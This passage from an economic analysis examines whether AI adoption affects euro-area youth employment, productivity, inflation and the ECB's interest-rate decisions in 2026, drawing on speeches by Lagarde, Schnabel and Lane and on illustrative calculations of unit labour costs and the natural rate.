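So far, the European findings match the American ones mainly in technology. In the United States, the gap remains even when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded. In the euro area, the large declines are in ICT, and the one study that applied the Stanford method to a country's whole private sector found no gap.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that Finnish structures and policies explain the difference, but they did not test this. Protection against dismissal is a poor explanation, because American employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, and European law leaves employers there free to do the same. If anything, an employer who finds it hard to dismiss people has more reason to hesitate before hiring a beginner.

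Slower adoption could explain a delay in the euro area as a whole, but it does not explain the Nordic results well. In Finland, 37% of employed people used generative AI at work in 2025. In Norway 35% did, which was the highest share in Europe according to the Norwegian researchers' figures. Timing does not fully explain the Finnish result either, because the American gap had already reached 15% two months before the Finnish data end.

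Part of the difference may come from the American data. The ADP records overrepresent large firms and occupations exposed to AI, and national surveys show a smaller gap. If the true American gap is well below 19%, Finland is less of an outlier. But Dominski and Lee also found the decline in nationally representative data, so the sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The evidence indicates that the number of young people working in technology in the euro area has fallen, and AI is one of several plausible causes. It does not support the general claim that AI is keeping young people out of first jobs. These findings are compatible with Lagarde's statement about redundancies. Her broader statement that the labour market showed no consequences yet was less well supported, because the Irish government had published evidence of a possible consequence eight days earlier.

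## Whether AI is a reason for lower interest rates

At the February hearing, Lagarde did not answer Markus Ferber's question about whether AI could allow central banks to set lower interest rates. She and two colleagues on the ECB's Executive Board addressed it over the next seven months. They accepted that AI might eventually reduce inflation, but none of them treated it as a reason to cut rates in 2026. The ECB raised rates twice that year because of an energy shock.

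### Whose argument it was

The unnamed American whose argument Ferber described was almost certainly Kevin Warsh. This is an inference, but Ferber's description fits no one else so well. Warsh was then in line to lead the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, and had become its chair by the start of July.

The argument for lower rates is that if AI makes workers much more productive, the economy can grow faster without pushing up prices. On this view, a central bank that keeps rates at a level suited to the old, slower growth holds back output and jobs for no benefit. If it waits until the productivity gain is certain, high rates will already have done the damage, because productivity statistics arrive late and rate changes take a year or more to have most of their effect.

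The best precedent is Alan Greenspan's policy as Fed chair in the 1990s. In *Navigating inflation and employment in an era of supply shocks and AI*, a speech given in New York eight days after the hearing, Schnabel (2026) recalled that Greenspan recognised the economy's growing capacity before the headline statistics showed it. Productivity then surged and proved him right. But he mainly held off raising rates when others wanted him to, which is a smaller step than cutting them.

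### How productivity lowers the cost of each unit

The link between productivity and prices is unit labour cost, the amount a firm pays its workers for each unit it produces:

unit labour cost = labour cost per hour ÷ output per hour

When changes are small, unit labour costs grow at roughly the rate of hourly labour costs minus the rate of productivity growth, measured as output per hour. If hourly labour costs rise by 3% and productivity by 1%, unit labour costs rise by about 2%, which is compatible with the ECB's inflation target.

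Suppose that each bookkeeper in the invented firm costs €40,000 a year and prepares 100 sets of accounts, so the labour in each set costs €400. The next year, everyone gets a 3% raise. Without AI, the labour in each set would cost €412. If AI lets each bookkeeper complete 104 sets, the labour in each costs about €396, and the firm can cut its prices slightly despite the raise.

A year later, the bookkeepers get another 3% raise but AI brings no further gain. The labour in each set now costs €408, and unit labour cost is growing by 3% a year again. A one-time gain in productivity therefore reduces inflation only while it is happening. To keep inflation lower for years, AI would have to make productivity grow faster in each of those years than it would have without AI.

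In the ECB staff's fast scenario, AI adds 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro area productivity growth. If wages did not respond, that would reduce growth in unit labour costs from 2% to about 1.65%, but wages probably would respond. If the bookkeepers negotiated raises of 7% instead of 3%, nearly all of the saving would go to them. The owner could also keep the saving as profit. In the BIS and EIB study, pay per worker was higher at firms that had adopted AI, so some of the gain had already gone into wages.

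The outcome Lagarde described in February, higher productivity without mass redundancies, is good for workers but gives less reason to lower interest rates. Workers who keep their jobs also keep some of their bargaining power, so they can claim part of the productivity gain. Unit labour costs therefore fall less than they would if AI weakened workers' position.

### Why AI may raise inflation first

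AI adds to spending before it adds to output, because companies first have to build data centres and buy chips. They also compete with everyone else for electricity and specialists. Schnabel concluded that in the short run AI was "more likely to be inflationary than disinflationary". The Next Web's *AI’s hopes and fears take over the world’s big central-bank gathering* (2026) put capital spending by the major AI firms at roughly $300 billion in 2025.

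Lane (2026) went through these effects in more detail in *AI and monetary policy*, a speech that a colleague delivered for him in Rome on 6 July. On energy, he cited an ECB estimate that gas prices in Europe could rise by around 9% by 2026 if gas-fired power met all the electricity demand of AI data centres. Even in this extreme case, those data centres would account for only about 2 percentage points of the rise.

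Households may also spend more in advance if they expect AI to make them richer, for example by buying a car or a bigger flat before the economy can produce more. Lane used this as his starting point but doubted that it would happen quickly. People don't know how large the gains will be or whether they will share in them, and someone who fears losing a job to AI may save more instead. He thought it more plausible that households would learn about the gains as they arrived, which would make the early inflationary effect much smaller.

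The effect on spending also depends on who receives the income. If AI makes workers more valuable, wages rise and people spend much of the increase. If the gains go to the owners of software and machines, who are richer on average and save more, demand and the pressure on prices grow less.

### The interest rate that keeps inflation steady

Economists call the real interest rate that balances saving and investment the natural rate, or R*. A real rate is an interest rate minus expected inflation. When the central bank sets the real rate below R*, it encourages spending, and when it sets the real rate above R*, it restrains spending:

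degree of restraint = policy rate − expected inflation − R*

Suppose the policy rate and expected inflation are both 2% and R* is zero. Restraint is then zero. If AI creates so many profitable investments that R* rises to 0.5%, restraint falls to −0.5 points, and the same policy rate now stimulates the economy. The central bank would have to raise its rate to 2.5% to remain neutral.

Schnabel used this reasoning against the argument for lower rates. Higher productivity growth makes new capital more profitable, which raises R*. A central bank that leaves its rate unchanged is then loosening policy, unless inflation falls by as much as R* rises. On this view, the ECB could accommodate an AI boom by not raising rates.

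A standard textbook model gives an idea of the size:

R* = impatience + θ × growth in consumption per person

Impatience is the return people demand for waiting, and θ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a rising path. With θ equal to 1, a common choice, each extra percentage point of growth raises R* by one point. The ECB staff's fast scenario would then raise R* by 0.3 to 0.4 points, slightly more than the usual quarter-point rate change. A lasting productivity boom would therefore leave the neutral policy rate higher than before once inflation had settled at 2%. The case for lower rates applies only to the transition, while costs are falling faster than spending is rising.

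Lane said that if AI raises the level of productivity and then stops, R* eventually returns to where it began, but if AI also speeds up research and invention, growth and R* both stay higher permanently.

He also described how AI could lower R* in Europe. Investors might move their money to the United States and China, where companies build AI or adopt it faster, while European firms pay to license the results. European incomes could still rise, but weak investment at home would lower R*. Lane saw some signs of this in euro area investors' large holdings of American technology shares. This would be a reason for lower rates, but a much less favourable one than Ferber's question suggested, because it depends on Europe attracting too little investment. Lane concluded that the net effect on R* was uncertain.

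Some evidence already suggested that R* was rising in the euro area. Schnabel pointed to a persistent rise in the real interest rates that markets expected far in the future. She attributed it to stronger expected growth, helped by German public spending and European reforms, and thought AI could reinforce it. The rise is therefore not evidence that AI had changed R* by March.

### Why timing decides the answer

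AI is a reason to cut interest rates if it has so far added more to what the economy can produce than to what people want to buy. The invented figures below show both effects as a percentage of what output would have been without AI.

| Year | Extra output the economy can produce | Extra spending if households anticipate the gain | Extra spending if households wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
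| 3 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

In year 1, spending exceeds the extra capacity whether or not households anticipate the gain, because companies are building data centres. If households do anticipate it, the excess is still 0.5 points in year 3 and disappears only in year 5. If they wait, capacity overtakes spending by year 3, and the central bank has room to cut interest rates.

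A rate cut in year 1 would add to inflation at first in either case. But rate changes work slowly, so a central bank that expected households to wait would want to start cutting before year 3. It would have to judge which column described the economy while the two still looked much alike, since the economy would be running above its capacity in both.

AI may also justify lower interest rates sooner in Europe than in the United States. If the construction of AI stays concentrated in America and China, it will add little to European investment and energy demand at first, while European firms could still use AI to produce more cheaply. But Lane noted that Europe would still pay more for commodities and other goods that AI producers need, and adopting AI may require investment in Europe too.

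### Schnabel's case for waiting

Schnabel argued for more caution than in Greenspan's day. American productivity was already accelerating by the mid-1990s, so the Fed was not relying on purely hypothetical gains, whereas euro area productivity growth "remains subdued". Productivity gains at only some firms would be enough to justify Lagarde's February remark, but the ECB has room to lower rates only if productivity grows across the whole economy.

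Her other reason was that people's expectations of inflation had become more fragile since prices surged in 2021 and 2022. If the ECB cut rates because of AI and inflation then returned, households might stop believing that the ECB would meet its 2% target. Workers would ask for larger raises, firms would raise prices in advance, and the ECB would need much higher rates to regain control of inflation. She recommended basing policy on the data "rather than relying on a still speculative narrative".

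The weakness in that advice is that economists would need more than eight years of data to detect the extra growth in the ECB staff's fast scenario. A central bank that waited for statistical proof would therefore wait for most of the decade the scenario covers.

But waiting does little harm when the effect is small. An extra 0.35 points of productivity growth would justify only a modest change in rates, and whether they should rise or fall would depend on what happens to spending. A gain large enough to justify big cuts would be much easier to detect. By the same calculation, an extra full point of growth would stand out after about a year. In practice, revisions and the Irish accounts would make it take longer, and the costs of reorganising work could hide part of the gain at first. Even so, the ECB would probably notice a boom large enough to justify substantially lower rates.

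Schnabel's speech also supports Lagarde on employment. It says research on firms links AI more with changes in tasks and higher productivity than with broad job losses. It also says redundancies might remain rare because Europe's population is ageing and immigration is slowing, after foreign-born workers accounted for about half of recent labour force growth. An employer that cannot fill a post can use AI to cover the work without making anyone redundant.

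### Warsh and Lagarde at Sintra

Warsh and Lagarde discussed the question on a panel with Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, which ended on 1 July. By then, Warsh was responsible for American interest rates. The Next Web reports that he called inflation too high, even as Fed officials had become more open to the idea that AI would eventually bring prices down.

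The word "eventually" makes this similar to what Schnabel had said in March. Most of the policymakers agreed that, with demand already strong, it would be risky to lower rates in anticipation of a leap in productivity. American output per hour had risen by about 2.2% in 2025, which looked more like a recovery from a weak period than a break with the past.

So the disagreement between Warsh's side and the ECB was narrower than Ferber's question implied. They differed on how soon the gains would arrive and how much evidence a central bank should require before acting on them. Nobody on the panel needed to settle that in July, because high inflation gave both central banks a reason not to cut.

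The participants also discussed a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which firms were reducing their hiring rather than planning mass layoffs. A central bank can adjust interest rates in response to a wave of dismissals, which soon raises unemployment, but a gradual fall in hiring is harder to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown or a shortage of suitable workers.

### What Lagarde said before and after February

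Lagarde's statement at the hearing on 26 February 2026 that AI was increasing productivity was unusually firm for her. In December 2025, Euronews (2025) reported her saying that AI played a central role in investment, which had gone into computing capacity, telecommunications networks, software and data, and that higher productivity could follow over time. On 5 February 2026, Newsquawk's *ECB President Lagarde (Q&A), on AI investments* (2026) recorded her as saying that the "interesting question" was how this investment affected productivity and inflation.

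By the summer, she was talking mainly about what Europe lacked. At Sintra, she said that Europe lagged in AI investment and in companies at the frontier of the technology, and that Europe and America were "sort of hostage to each other" in making progress. In August, according to Euronews, she argued that the EU's single market was too fragmented to support its ambition to compete in AI. A company facing different rules in each country finds it harder to grow large enough to pay for expensive technology. In September, she appealed in Vienna for more AI financing.

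Lagarde returned to the Parliament's economic committee on 28 September and came close to answering Ferber. She said AI "could contribute" to reducing inflationary pressure in the long run by raising productivity and lowering production costs, according to Executive Digest's *Lagarde vê na IA potencial para reduzir pressões inflacionistas a longo prazo* (2026) ("Lagarde sees potential in AI to reduce inflationary pressures in the long term"). She accepted the mechanism he had described but put its effect in the future. In February, she had said that AI was raising productivity but had not mentioned prices.

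The ECB had raised rates 18 days earlier, so this was not a promise of lower ones. It also leaves open what happens in the near term, when Schnabel expected AI to push inflation up. On 5 November, Lagarde warned that inflation risks persisted while trends in energy and AI diverged, according to the headline of *EZB-Mitglied Lagarde warnt, dass Inflationsrisiken fortbestehen, während Energie- und KI-Trends auseinanderlaufen* (2026). Skai.gr summed up her last hearing before the Parliament, on 30 November, as stronger growth with continuing risks in the headline of *Λαγκάρντ στην τελευταία της ακρόαση στο Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* (2026) ("Lagarde at her last hearing in the European Parliament").

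The headlines on her remarks from August to November are about investment, market fragmentation, inflation and energy, and none mentions redundancies. This suggests that either she or the reporters changed emphasis, but it is not evidence that she withdrew or came to doubt the February claim.

Lane did warn in his July speech that AI could intensify job cuts in a recession, because employers could use it to replace the workers they dismiss. People who lose their jobs spend less, which would deepen the downturn. The ECB would then have a reason to cut rates, but it would be falling demand rather than the productivity boom in Ferber's question. Lane's warning is consistent with Goldman Sachs's finding that American companies have tended to save layoffs from automation for downturns.

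The ECB published several other speeches on AI in the autumn, including *A new age of capital* (2026) on 14 September, *The AI opportunity for Europe* (2026) on 13 October and *AI adoption in Europe* (2026) on 30 October. The September speech may be the one Lagarde gave in Vienna, since its subtitle mentions growth, sovereignty and AI, which matches the subject of that speech. The October speeches are not reliable evidence of her views, because their titles do not name a speaker and several Executive Board members speak about AI. For example, EconoTimes reported that Vice-President Boris Vujčić gave a speech in December with a very similar title, "The AI opportunity for the euro area and the ECB".

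### What the ECB did with rates

When Ferber asked his question, the ECB had more room to consider lower rates than at any time later that year. Inflation was 1.7% in January, and in December ECB staff had expected it to stay below 2% in 2026 and 2027. The conflict in Iran then disrupted energy markets and shipping. By September, energy prices were 18.9% higher than a year earlier and overall inflation was 3.8%, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Holds Rates as Annual Euro Area Inflation Reaches 3.8%* (2026).

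The ECB responded by raising interest rates twice, by a quarter of a percentage point each time. Lagarde and Vujčić announced the first rise on 11 June in *Monetary policy statement* (2026) and the second on 10 September in another *Monetary policy statement* (2026). The September statement attributes the decision to inflation caused by the conflict in the Middle East, and AI is not part of that explanation. The accompanying forecasts put inflation at 3.0% in 2026, 2.5% in 2027 and 2.1% in 2028.

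The two rises took the deposit rate, which banks earn on money they keep at the ECB overnight, from 2% to 2.5%. That equalled the inflation that staff forecast for 2027, so the real rate was zero. The ECB had therefore done little more than keep pace with higher expected inflation.

The Governing Council left the deposit rate at 2.5% at its latest meeting, on 29 October. *Holding Steady and Moving On* (Vanderhulst, 2026) reports that the decision was unanimous and places it in the context of surging energy prices and rising long-term borrowing costs. *ECB holds rates at 2.5%* (Euronews, 2026) also points to turmoil in the French bond market. Neither article gives AI a role in the decision.

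AI's absence is unsurprising because energy prices have a much larger effect. If energy accounts for about a tenth of household spending, close to its usual weight in the inflation index, an 18.9% rise in energy prices adds about 1.9 percentage points to inflation, roughly the gap between 3.8% and the 2% target. In the ECB staff's fast AI scenario, AI would reduce growth in unit labour costs by at most 0.4 percentage points a year, and by that much only if workers got no share of the gain. The ECB would therefore have had little reason to cut rates even if it had fully accepted the argument in Ferber's question. Markets expected its next move to be another rise, in December.
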